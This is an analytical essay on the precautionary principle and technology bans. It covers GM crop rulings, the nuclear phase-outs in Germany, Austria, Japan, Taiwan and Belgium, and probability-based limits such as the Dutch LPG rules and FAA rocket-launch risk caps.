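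The demand for independent tests was reasonable, because the developer had run or paid for much of the safety research. Requiring that the public be satisfied before the moratorium was lifted was much harder to justify. A study can measure toxicity, but no result guarantees public satisfaction, and opponents could keep the moratorium in place by remaining unconvinced. It was still in force more than a decade later. Bangladesh approved a similar aubergine in 2013, and a randomised trial there found that farmers who grew it had higher yields and spent less on pesticides. The trial is good evidence of the benefits India gave up, though it was not designed to detect long-term health effects.

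The Philippine Supreme Court went further in December 2015 and stopped field trials of Bt aubergine. Philippine rules for environmental cases require courts to apply the precautionary principle when a causal link lacks full scientific certainty. The judges cited conflicting expert testimony and the possibility of serious and irreversible harm. They also struck down the government's rules on GM crops. The court reversed itself in July 2016 because the trials had already finished, which made the case moot.

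The weakness of the first ruling is that stopping field trials because of uncertainty also stops the work that would reduce that uncertainty. Field trials are one of the main ways to find out whether a crop spreads its genes or harms other insects. A court could still reasonably halt a trial that might itself cause an irreversible release, but that decision should depend on whether the trial site is properly contained.

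In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals halted the commercial growing of Bt aubergine and Golden Rice, citing the lack of scientific certainty about their effects. It revoked the permits until the government submitted proof that the crops were safe and that it had met all legal requirements. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A can blind and kill young children. Philippine regulators had approved Golden Rice for food in 2019 and for cultivation in 2021.

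Almost any new food would fail that test if opponents could find an expert to dispute its safety. The Commission's conditions would also have required a court or regulator to consider what happens to children who go without the rice.

Mexico's case depended on whether its government had done a proper risk assessment. In February 2023 the government banned GM maize in tortillas and dough and ordered officials to phase it out of other foods and animal feed. Mexico argued that its people eat far more maize than Americans do, much of it lightly processed, so foreign safety studies might not apply to them. It also wanted to protect native varieties, which farmers there have bred for thousands of years.

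The United States challenged the measures under the North American trade agreement, and in December 2024 a panel upheld every claim. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were legitimate but found that Mexico had not based the measures on an adequate risk assessment. The argument about diet was plausible, and Mexico could have tested it by estimating how much GM maize and weedkiller residue people ate. Mexico withdrew the food measures in early 2025 and then amended its constitution to prohibit planting GM maize. The United States had not challenged restrictions on planting, where the risk to native varieties is most direct.

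### Sunstein's objection and the replies

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the principle cannot guide anyone, because every option carries some risk. A ban on GM crops may prevent unknown harm to health, but it may also leave people hungry or exposed to more pesticide. If plausible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both the crop and the ban. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they focus on one danger, often one that is new or easy to picture. He accepts weak versions, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, as sensible but almost too obvious to dispute.

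Stirling replies that a regulator should apply precaution to every option, including doing nothing. In his view, a regulator that examines the risks of a new technology but not those of the old one has misapplied the principle. He also wants precaution to start earlier, when assessors decide which dangers, benefits and alternatives to study. He cites DES, a drug doctors once gave to pregnant women, as a case where regulators did not look closely enough at the claimed benefits. An assessor following this advice would ask what Golden Rice might do to health, whether vitamin pills would work better, and how many children would go without either.

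This answers the charge of bias but not the whole objection. Regulators who find plausible harm in every option still have to choose one, and applying the same suspicion to each gives them no basis for choosing.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel requires any version of the principle to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. If a version recommends a measure, it must not also forbid that measure by the same standard of harm and evidence. Among the measures that meet this consistency requirement, efficiency means that a regulator should prefer the one that does the least damage.

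Suppose a regulator adopts a rule to prevent any catastrophe for which scientists have a credible mechanism. A new gas might destroy the ozone layer through a known reaction, while banning it would make refrigerators somewhat more expensive. The rule recommends a ban. It avoids Sunstein's paradox because it does not also forbid the ban, since more expensive refrigerators are not a catastrophe.

Steel's test probably does not support a ban on Golden Rice. Vitamin A deficiency is serious and well documented, so a version of the precautionary principle strict enough to ban the rice because its long-term effects are uncertain would also rule out a ban that leaves children deficient. The regulator would have to reject that version or find a measure that avoids both harms, such as approving the rice with monitoring while continuing to supply vitamin pills. Steel's reply therefore makes the principle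 coherent by having it support fewer bans than some of its advocates want.

### How often precaution is wrong

Regulators who must decide before harm is proven may ban something harmless or permit something dangerous. Supporters of precaution cite a long record of the second error, including asbestos, benzene and lead in petrol, where governments ignored early warnings. These cases show that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but they were chosen because the warnings turned out to be right, so they cannot be used to estimate how often warnings are wrong.

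In 2013 the European Environment Agency published Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner's review of alleged false alarms. They found 88 cases in the literature that critics had described as needless regulation, but accepted only four as genuine false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, a fungal disease of maize and the 1976 US campaign against swine flu. In many of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no regulation had followed the alarm.

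The review is good evidence that critics often cite weak examples, but it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautionary measures are mistaken. The 88 cases were accusations of error rather than a sample of all precautionary measures, so they leave out needless bans that nobody wrote about. The review also did not count a case as a false alarm while the science was unsettled. The science may stay unsettled for a long time after a ban because the product has no users to study, whereas the harm from a wrongly permitted chemical eventually shows up in hospital patients.

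A count of errors also doesn't show how much harm each one did. One mistaken ban on a valuable product could do more harm than dozens of mistaken bans on food dyes. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), for example, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over the previous decade.

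That figure assumes the rice was available from the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one followed in 2005. Breeders then had to move the trait into varieties that farmers would grow, and in 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading line yielded less than comparable local rice. The institute switched to another line, which regulators approved several years later. Breeding problems therefore probably caused much of the delay in Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate. Supporters of the rice answer that regulation also slowed the breeding, because strict limits on field trials made it harder to identify a poor line early.

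The Philippine halt of 2024 is easier to attribute to precaution, because regulators had already approved the rice and farmers had begun to grow it. The resulting loss depends on how many children with vitamin A deficiency would have eaten the rice and whether they got the vitamin in some other way. Even a small fraction of the loss Wesseler and Zilberman estimated would be a lot to accept to avoid a harm for which the court had little specific evidence.

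### When to ban, wait or permit

Kaivanto's model compares the two errors. It covers only weak versions of the precautionary principle, where every loss is finite and people are willing to trade one against another. He pairs them with a weak "innovation principle", under which regulators must count what society loses by blocking a technology. In the model, the regulator can ban the technology, permit it, or wait and monitor.

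The choice depends on two quantities. The first is the ratio *R* of the expected cost of wrongly banning to the expected cost of wrongly permitting. As in the break-even formula, each expected cost includes the probability that the regulator is making that error. The second is *d*, which measures how well current studies can separate harmful products from harmless ones. If harmless products score 0 on average in a study and harmful ones score *d*, with a standard deviation of 1, the regulator minimises expected cost by banning any product that scores above

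x = d/2 + ln(R)/d.

Suppose d is 1 and a mistaken permission has twice the expected cost of a mistaken ban, so R is 0.5. The cut-off is then about −0.19, and the regulator would ban about 88% of harmful products and about 58% of harmless ones. If the two errors had equal expected costs, the cut-off would rise to 0.5, and the regulator would ban 69% of harmful products and 31% of harmless ones.

As the costs become more unequal, the cut-off moves so far that hardly any study result could change the decision, so there is no reason to wait for one. Kaivanto's formula produces ranges that depend on the regulator's tolerance for surprise, so he does not give fixed ones. The table is for a regulator who acts at once only if there is at most a 0.4% chance that a study would point the other way.

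| Separation *d* | Chance that a harmful product scores above a harmless one | Imbalance in expected costs needed to act without waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Any |
| 0.5 | 64% | About 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 76% | About 23 to 1 |
| 2 | 92% | About 1,500 to 1 |

With a separation of 1, the regulator should ban at once if the expected loss from a mistaken permission is more than about 23 times that from a mistaken ban. It should permit at once if the expected loss from a mistaken ban is larger by the same factor, and otherwise wait for study results. Better studies make waiting more attractive because their results are more likely to be right. If studies are useless, waiting has no benefit, and the model reduces to the break-even formula.

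This gives precaution a narrower role than the Wingspread signatories intended. In the model, uncertainty justifies a ban only when permitting a technology could be much more costly than prohibiting it. Kaivanto also requires the regulator to specify a measure before calculating anything, since a ban, a label and an emissions limit have different costs.

The model can include the value of keeping options open. A moratorium usually lets the regulator decide later with better evidence. The regulator loses that chance if permission is irreversible, as it might be when a crop can spread its genes to wild relatives. Kaivanto counts the lost chance among the losses from wrongly permitting a crop.

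Stirling would reject much of this approach. He argues that precaution should not be treated in probabilistic terms when nobody knows the probabilities or even the full range of outcomes. Before 1974, for example, no calculation about CFCs would have included damage to the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of the mechanism. Kaivanto answers that a weak version of the principle can work with a very wide probability distribution. That helps with dangers people have identified but cannot measure well, but not with dangers nobody has identified. For those, Stirling's advice to look for blind spots and compare several alternatives is more useful than a formula.

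Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will dispute every number in the model. He also expects distrust of science to polarise them. People who think studies are worthless will see no point in waiting for more, so they will demand either an immediate ban or immediate permission, depending on whether they fear the technology more than the ban.

Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product for a limited time and on a limited number of people while the regulator watches. Because the trial is small, wrongly permitting the product does little harm, so it makes sense to wait for evidence before deciding on a ban. A contained field trial of a crop limits harm in much the same way. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes could work for particular uses of AI but not for general-purpose AI models, because these have so many uses that nobody could list the consequences of a wrong decision.

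## Banning by public decision: the nuclear phase-outs

Under the other four tests, regulators need some evidence of harm before they can ban a technology, but voters and legislators can ban one even if experts agree that the risk is small. Voters or legislators in Austria, Germany, Taiwan and Belgium decided to give up nuclear power, although the Belgian parliament has since repealed its decision.

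The main argument for public refusal is consent. Most people who live near a reactor never agreed to the risk, unlike rock climbers, who choose theirs. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr roughly estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. A household cannot opt out of the risk from a nearby power station, so a public vote is the closest substitute for individual consent.

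Supporters also point to later generations, who will have to look after radioactive waste without having used the electricity or had a vote. They add that a risk is harder to justify when people can get the same benefit more safely. A patient might accept an operation with a 1 in 100 chance of death if it is the only cure, but refuse one with a 1 in 10,000 chance if a safer pill works just as well. All of these arguments can hold even if the official risk estimate is correct.

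### The Kalkar decision

In 1972 German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Fast breeders produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An appeals court thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a dangerous plant and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

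In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It ruled that only the legislature could decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the choice deeply affected citizens' freedom and living conditions. Parliament had made that choice by passing the act, and it did not have to declare separately that it accepted the risk. Nobody could yet know whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful, and the judges said they had no legal criteria for replacing the politicians' judgement with their own.

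The court also decided how much risk citizens must bear. Regulators could license a reactor without being absolutely certain that it would never cause damage. But they had to require the best protection that science and technology allowed, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower its probability had to be. The court gave no number. It set the threshold at "practical reason" and said that all citizens must bear the uncertainty beyond it, which comes from the limits of human knowledge. This is the "residual risk" of German nuclear law. Robert Rybski, a legal scholar, notes that the court has applied the idea consistently since 1978, despite controversy.

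A single citizen therefore could not block a reactor that met the legal standard, but parliament could withdraw its permission for all reactors. Parliament might even have a duty to reconsider its original decision if new developments called it into question.

The Kalkar reactor never ran. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, the builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the governing party of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power and the plant could not get an operating licence. The project ended in March 1991 for political reasons.

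### Austria's referendum

On 5 November 1978, three months after the Kalkar ruling, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf. The no side won with 50.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 out of about 3.2 million votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month and put the ban into the constitution in 1999.

The result reflected more than Austrians' views of the risk. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed in office and won the next election. The vote came almost five months before the accident at Three Mile Island, so voters were not reacting to a recent meltdown.

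Austria's ban has lasted for nearly fifty years. The country had never depended on nuclear power and had plenty of hydropower, so going without it was easier than it would be for most countries. The ban still had a drawback, because utilities later built a coal-fired plant a few miles from the unused reactor.

### Germany after Fukushima

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power before 2011. A 2002 law capped the electricity each plant could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years, and required the plant to close once it reached its cap. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government raised the caps enough to keep the plants running for another 12 years on average. It called nuclear power a "bridging technology" that would help with climate protection, costs and security of supply.

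The tsunami struck Fukushima on 11 March 2011, three months after the extension became law. According to a 2012 German report to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, Merkel's government and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants ordered a safety review of every plant on 14 March and shut the seven oldest for three months. An eighth plant, Krümmel, was already out of service.

Officials based this moratorium on an existing power to halt dangerous plants. In 2013 an administrative court in Hesse ruled that the order for the Biblis plant was unlawful because the state ministry had not given the operator, RWE, a hearing and had not met the legal conditions for a shutdown. Even when the public has turned against a technology, officials who use an ordinary safety law need evidence of a danger, whereas parliament can change the law itself.

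The federal government faced strong political pressure to do so. On 27 March voters in Baden-Württemberg removed a state government that had firmly supported nuclear power. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, writes that the federal government "got the message".

### What the Reactor Safety Commission found

The Reactor Safety Commission, a group of technical experts who advise the government, reported on 17 May. According to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*, it concluded that a tsunami like the one in Japan was practically impossible in Germany. The Fukushima plant could not withstand a tsunami expected about once in 1,000 years, while German plants took account of earthquakes expected once in 10,000 years and floods expected once in 100,000 years. The German plants also had more emergency generators, at least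 two of which were protected against outside impacts.

Some readers concluded the opposite. *Report from an expert commission on the safety of reactors* (2011), by the Polish research centre OSW, stated that none of the seventeen reactors had passed. According to The Local, the commission's chairman, Rudolf Wieland, made the milder claim that no plant had received the highest grade on every criterion. The grades measured how much protection a plant had beyond what its licence required, so a plant could miss the top grade and still comply with the law.

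The experts made no recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest plants, according to the Umweltbundesamt's official chronicle entry *RSK publishes safety review report*. They also found no consistent link between a plant's age and its safety margin, because operators had added separate emergency systems to some older plants. This finding weakened the technical case for closing plants by age.

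The experts had only two months for the review, so they had to assume many of their criteria instead of deriving them scientifically. They graded how well plants would cope with particular events but did not calculate a new probability of an accident.

### The Ethics Commission's argument

Merkel appointed a second group, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply. Its seventeen members included the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a cardinal, a trade union leader and the head of the chemical company BASF. They worked for eight weeks, and their report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), stated that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed since Fukushima, but that people's perception of them had.

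They gave three reasons for the change. The accident had happened in a technologically advanced country. Weeks later, nobody could say how large the damage would be or where it would end. And the tsunami was bigger than the plant's designers had allowed for, so their safety calculations had rested on a false assumption.

The members disagreed about how to judge such a risk. Some rejected nuclear power categorically, arguing that engineers calculate accident probabilities within assumed design limits, so the worst disasters may fall outside the calculation. They also argued that a society cannot use nuclear disasters as lessons the way road builders use accidents. In their view, the possible damage has no clear limit in space or time, and nobody is entitled to ask others to bear it.

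Other members thought that every source of energy carries some risk and that the only sensible approach is to compare those risks. On this view, nuclear power might be justified in one country but not in another, depending on the alternatives. These members thought Germany should replace its reactors because it could do so with less risky sources.

Both sides agreed that a rational person need not compare risks by multiplying the size of each harm by its probability. They thought it reasonable to consider a rare disaster worse than a series of small accidents, even if both kill the same number of people on average.

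That claim is defensible, and Dutch planning limits also give extra weight to disasters. But it leaves open how much extra weight they should get. The American advisers' 1980 proposal would have counted 1,000 deaths in one accident as about 4,000. Under that weighting, a reactor would still count as safer than a replacement that killed ten times as many people on average.

The categorical argument excludes this comparison because it rules out weighing a nuclear disaster at all. But climate change can also cause damage without clear limits in space or time, so the same reasoning would forbid replacing reactors with coal. The commission partly recognised this and wrote that fossil fuels could not simply replace nuclear power. All its members accepted the practical rule that reactors should close as soon as less risky sources could replace them, and they thought this possible within ten years.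 The recommendation therefore depended on a prediction about what would replace the reactors.

### Had any accident estimate changed?

No official body revised its estimate of the chance of an accident at a German plant. The Ethics Commission said the risks were unchanged, and the reactor safety experts gave no new probability. The Constitutional Court later noted that the lawmakers' explanation of the phase-out mentioned only a reassessment of known risks.

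The global accident record could still have supported a higher estimate of the risk. Before Fukushima, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years with two severe core-damage accidents, or one every 7,000 reactor-years. The third accident raised the rate to about one every 4,700, so an analyst who relied only on this record would have raised the estimated risk by half. The Reactor Safety Commission could reasonably answer that the third accident had a cause that barely applied to Germany. But the disaster also showed that safety experts in a rich country could badly underestimate a natural hazard, which was relevant to Germany too.

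### The phase-out law and the 2016 ruling

The German parliament passed the phase-out law by 513 votes to 79. The law took effect on 6 August 2011, immediately closing eight reactors and setting closing dates for the other nine between 2015 and the end of 2022.

Kersten asks why Germany accepted the risk for another decade if it was unacceptable. He observes that the government used the Ethics Commission's report to justify ending nuclear power and the Reactor Safety Commission's report to justify continuing it until 2022. He still considers the phase-out law constitutional, because parliament could take account of energy supply, prices and the climate. These considerations therefore affected how quickly Germany ended nuclear power.

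Three energy companies, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, challenged the law, arguing that parliament had extended the reactors' lives and then reversed itself within months without new evidence of danger. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, the Constitutional Court accepted that there was no such evidence but upheld most of the law. It reasoned that a nuclear accident is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage, so judging the risk depends heavily on politics and public acceptance. Parliament could therefore respond to an event that changed only public awareness of the risk.

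The court limited parliament's freedom to act on public fear. Serious interference with people's rights needs weighty reasons based on dangers that are "realistically recognisable". A change in public values would often not justify a sudden policy change that destroyed protected investments. The phase-out met this standard because it removed a real risk 12 years earlier than planned.

On compensation, the judges treated different losses differently:

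- **The 2010 extension.** Parliament could cancel it without paying. The extension covered about 1,800 terawatt-hours, roughly three years of Germany's electricity use, but the companies had given nothing in return for it and had only three months to rely on it.
- **The 2002 allowances.** These had been part of a settlement over the original phase-out. The new closing dates left RWE and Vattenfall unable to use up large parts of theirs, while their competitors had capacity to spare. Parliament had to let them use the allowances or provide some other remedy.
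- **New investments.** Companies that had spent money because they legitimately relied on the extension were entitled to a settlement for what they lost.

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) found that it had never taken effect and that the legislature still had to act. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in total. The public may not need proof of danger to reject a technology, but taxpayers may have to compensate companies when the rules change.

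After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, parliament let the last three reactors run slightly longer than planned, through the winter, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

### Deaths and costs in Germany

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how the electricity system would have run without the reactor closures. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution.

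An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), estimated a higher cost, about $12 billion a year. It put additional deaths at 1,100 a year and valued the harm from pollution at $8.7 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. That is about $7.9 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value assigned to a statistical life.

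WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives a larger toll of 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of additional carbon dioxide by March 2026. The peer-reviewed estimate is better evidence because WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power and estimated the deaths from general World Health Organization factors.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A simple calculation supports this. If the closures they studied removed ten reactors, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of severe core damage per year (the world's historical rate), the chance of an accident at one of them would be about 0.25% a year. Avoiding those accidents would be worth €3 billion a year only if each accident cost about €1.2 trillion, and €8 billion a year only if each cost €3.2 trillion. The Japanese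 government's estimate of the cost of Fukushima had reached about ¥23 trillion by 2023, or roughly €150 billion.

Supporters of the phase-out can reply that Germany could have closed its coal plants instead. Some of the deaths therefore result from weak policy on coal as well as from the nuclear decision. The closures may also have encouraged investment in wind and solar power, an effect that would be hard to detect in a study of hourly operations. German coal power fell sharply in 2023, the year the last reactors closed.

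These replies reduce how much of the harm can be blamed on the phase-out, but not to zero. Germany could have burned even less coal if it had kept the reactors open while wind and solar power grew.

The study counts deaths and money but not consent, as supporters can also point out. However, the people who breathed the additional pollution had not consented either, and some lived outside Germany. A majority can refuse one risk only by accepting another, which may fall on different people, including later generations, who inherit less nuclear waste but more carbon dioxide. The Ethics Commission's condition that less risky sources replace the reactors would have met this objection, but Germany did not satisfy it for several years.

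### Electricity prices and deaths in Japan

Japan shut down all its reactors in the years after Fukushima. New safety rules and local opposition kept most of them closed, and judges sometimes intervened, as at the Ikata plant in 2017. Utilities burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effect on health by comparing regions. Electricity prices had risen more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. The economists found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities.

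Those cities hold about 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country reacted the same way, the national death toll would be about 4,600. The economists concluded that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

Whether that is right depends on which figures one compares. Few if any people have died from radiation, but Fukushima prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths, many of them among evacuees, to hardship after the disaster. The toll from higher prices exceeds that number only if the estimate for the cities holds nationally. The study also leaves out any deaths that the shutdown may have prevented by averting other accidents. On the other hand, it omits deaths from the additional air pollution, so it may understate the shutdown's harm.

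A government could have avoided some of these deaths without restarting a reactor, for example by helping poor and elderly people pay for heating. The study is therefore stronger evidence against an abrupt, unprepared shutdown than against phase-outs in general.

### Taiwan and Belgium

Taiwan closed its last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, on 17 May 2025, when its 40-year licence expired. The governing party had long promised a "nuclear-free homeland". In a 2018 referendum, voters had repealed a legal deadline for closing all reactors, but the government let the licences run out anyway. Four days before the closure, opposition parties in parliament changed the law to allow extensions of up to 20 years.

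On 23 August 2025 Taiwan held a referendum on restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant if the authorities confirmed that it was safe. About 4.3 million people voted yes and 1.5 million voted no. The proposal failed because it needed yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, or about 5 million people, so the plant stayed closed. The quorum worked like a burden of proof on those who wanted to change the existing policy. In November 2025 the economy ministry nevertheless accepted an assessment that a restart was feasible, subject to safety inspections.

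Supporters of a restart stressed that Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, that China could block those imports, and that Taiwan's chip factories need a great deal of electricity. They did not rely on a lower estimate of the chance of an accident. Opponents pointed to earthquakes and the lack of a permanent site for nuclear waste, both decades-old problems.

Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, when reactors supplied about half its electricity. The law banned new plants and limited existing ones to 40 years of operation, so the last would close in 2025. Successive governments postponed some of the closures because they feared shortages. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to keep two reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. On 15 May 2025 parliament voted 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to repeal the phase-out, including the ban on new reactors.

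Concern about energy supply and prices contributed more to the Belgian reversal than any new safety finding did, as in Germany in 2010. A public refusal is most likely to last where people can easily do without the technology, as in Austria, and less likely to last where a country already depends on it and the replacement is expensive or comes from an unreliable supplier.

Repealing a ban does not necessarily bring the technology back. Engie, which runs Belgium's reactors, closed two more in the months after the vote. It had spent years preparing to shut them down and did not want to extend their lives.

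## Whether a stated probability has ever triggered a prohibition

Germany closed its reactors without a new estimate of the chance of an accident, and the United States banned Orange No. 17 although the estimated risk was tiny. In both cases something other than a calculated probability decided the outcome. To show that a probability did trigger a prohibition, a case has to meet four conditions:

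1. Someone stated a number before the decision.
2. A rule already named the limit.
3. Crossing the limit led to the halt.
4. A lower number would have changed the outcome.

The first two conditions exclude numbers that officials produce afterwards to defend a choice, and limits they invent once they know the estimate. The third excludes halts that had some other cause. A halt here includes refusing a licence or stopping a single use. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Orange No. 17 fails it because no estimate, however low, could have prevented the dye's prohibition.

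### Dutch limits near hazardous sites

The Netherlands provides the clearest case that meets all four conditions. A decree, *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), set a limit of 1 in a million per year for most homes, schools, hospitals and other "vulnerable" places near sites that handle dangerous substances. The figure is the chance that an accident at the site would kill a person who stayed in that place all year without protection. It therefore overstates the risk to a real resident, who spends part of the day elsewhere.

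The decree bars the authorities that issue permits and approve building plans from allowing a new plant that would put a vulnerable place above the limit, or new homes where the risk from an existing plant exceeds it. For small offices, restaurants and scattered houses, 1 in a million is only a target, which officials must take into account but may exceed. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar distinction in the United States, where oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

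If an existing site exposed a vulnerable place to a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year, officials had three years to bring the risk below that level. They generally had until 2010 to bring risks from existing sites down to 1 in a million. The minister could exempt an area from the stricter limit only if the risk there was no higher than 1 in 100,000, available techniques could not reduce it, and an important interest required the exception.

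The rule most visibly affected filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) for cars. For most of these stations, the ministry converted the limit into distances. A station that sold up to 1,500 cubic metres a year met the limit of 1 in 100,000 if no vulnerable building stood within 25 metres of the point where tankers unloaded, or within 15 metres of the underground tank. If a building was closer, the owner had to move the unloading point or stop selling LPG.

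The environment ministry's inspectors visited 81 stations in 2006, according to VROM-Inspectie's *Sanering LPG-tankstations*. The government had recorded 43 of them as closed to LPG, with compensation. At 41 of these, the authorities had withdrawn the permit and sales had stopped. One of the remaining two carried on because its owner had found a way to move the unloading point. Local authorities had not reported on the other 38 stations. Sixteen of those still broke the limit, and nine of the sixteen planned to move the unloading point.

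These stations meet the fourth condition because owners could keep selling LPG by lowering the calculated risk. Suppose a house stood 60 metres from the unloading point of a station that sold 1,200 cubic metres a year. The station met the limit of 1 in 100,000 but not the stricter one, which required a distance of 110 metres. If the owner cut sales below 1,000 cubic metres a year, the required distance fell to 45 metres and the station complied. The industry also agreed to fit better hoses and put heat-resistant coatings on its tankers, so that the ministry could shorten the distances for all stations.

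However, officials usually checked these stations with a tape measure and did not calculate a separate probability for each one, so the result depended on the ministry's model of a typical station. The decree allowed for errors in the model. If new calculation rules showed that a site exceeded a limit, officials had three or five years to correct it, depending on which limit.

*Beleidsdoorlichting externe veiligheid inrichtingen*, a review for the infrastructure ministry by Blekemolen, Bos and colleagues (2013), reports that the programme eventually dealt with about 130 LPG stations. Larger industrial sites took longer to comply. About 65 broke the rules in 2004, and 14 still did in October 2012, after the 2010 deadline. At most sites other than LPG stations, companies could comply by adding safety measures, so the limit led to upgrades more often than closures.

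The same decree also sets benchmarks for accidents that kill many people, but these had much less effect. Officials must compare a site's risk with limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for a hundred or more, and 1 in a billion for a thousand or more. They may approve a site that exceeds these benchmarks if they explain why. Blekemolen and colleagues cite an evaluation that found this duty had an "extremely limited" demonstrable effect on the size of the risk. The contrast supports the second condition, because officials calculated both kinds of risk but had to obey a limit on only one.

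In 2024 a general environmental law replaced the decree and kept the limit of 1 in a million.

### Rocket launches in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches. An operator must show that a launch would cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public on the ground. The risk to any one person must also be no more than 1 in a million per launch.

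Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of exploding, and an explosion would kill or seriously injure 0.005 bystanders on average. Multiplying the two gives 0.0001 expected casualties, which is exactly the limit. Because the limit applies to the average number of casualties rather than the chance that someone gets hurt, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in a million chance of a hundred both satisfy the rule. If companies launched 200 rockets a year, all at the limit, they would cause one casualty every 50 years on average.

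An operator whose launch exceeds the risk limit can choose another flight path, clear people from an area or wait for different weather. Wind and temperature can focus the blast wave from an explosion on a distant town, breaking windows there, so a rocket that is forbidden to fly in the morning may be allowed to fly that afternoon.

The best-known refusal concerned SpaceX's Starship SN8, a prototype that flew from Texas in December 2020. The FAA said afterwards that it had refused SpaceX's request to exceed the maximum allowed public risk. SpaceX launched anyway. The rocket crashed on landing without hurting anyone. The FAA then made the company suspend tests that could endanger the public until the agency had completed an investigation and approved SpaceX's corrective actions.

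The refusal meets all four conditions, since SpaceX would not have needed a waiver if the estimate had been lower. But SpaceX flew despite the limit. The later suspension was a penalty for breaching the licence, not a response to a probability. SpaceX flew the next prototype less than two months after SN8.

The FAA can also relax the limit. It granted waivers for some earlier missions, and in 2016 it replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would have exceeded the old limit but met the new one.

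### The Davis-Besse reactor

In 2001 inspectors found cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel at several American nuclear plants. A cracked tube could break away and let cooling water escape. The NRC wanted the plants at greatest risk to shut down for inspection by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until a refuelling stop on 30 March 2002, according to Public Citizen's *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor*. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

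The staff did estimate the added core damage frequency, at between 1.1 and 130 in a million per reactor-year, according to NRC slides reproduced by the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS (2002). The plant's ordinary frequency, leaving out events such as earthquakes, was 66 in a million. Under its guidance on changes to a plant's licence, the NRC normally rejects increases above 10 in a million per reactor-year. The staff's range therefore ran from well below the guideline to 13 times its value.

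In a report dated 30 November 2001, which NIRS also quoted, staff accepted that the added risk could exceed the normal numerical guidelines but concluded that it would not be an "undue risk" to the public. That phrase reflects the legal test of adequate protection, so exceeding the guidelines could not force a shutdown.

When the plant shut down, workers found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a cavity through the steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel liner was holding back the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

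A draft GAO report later stated that the NRC's estimate had exceeded the levels the NRC generally accepted, and the NRC (2004) replied that this was "not factually correct". Such a dispute is possible partly because a high yearly rate can mean only a small probability over a few weeks. At the top of the staff's range, the added chance of core damage during the seven-week delay was about 1 in 60,000. A guideline cannot work as a trigger unless it specifies whether it applies to the yearly rate or to the total probability over the period.

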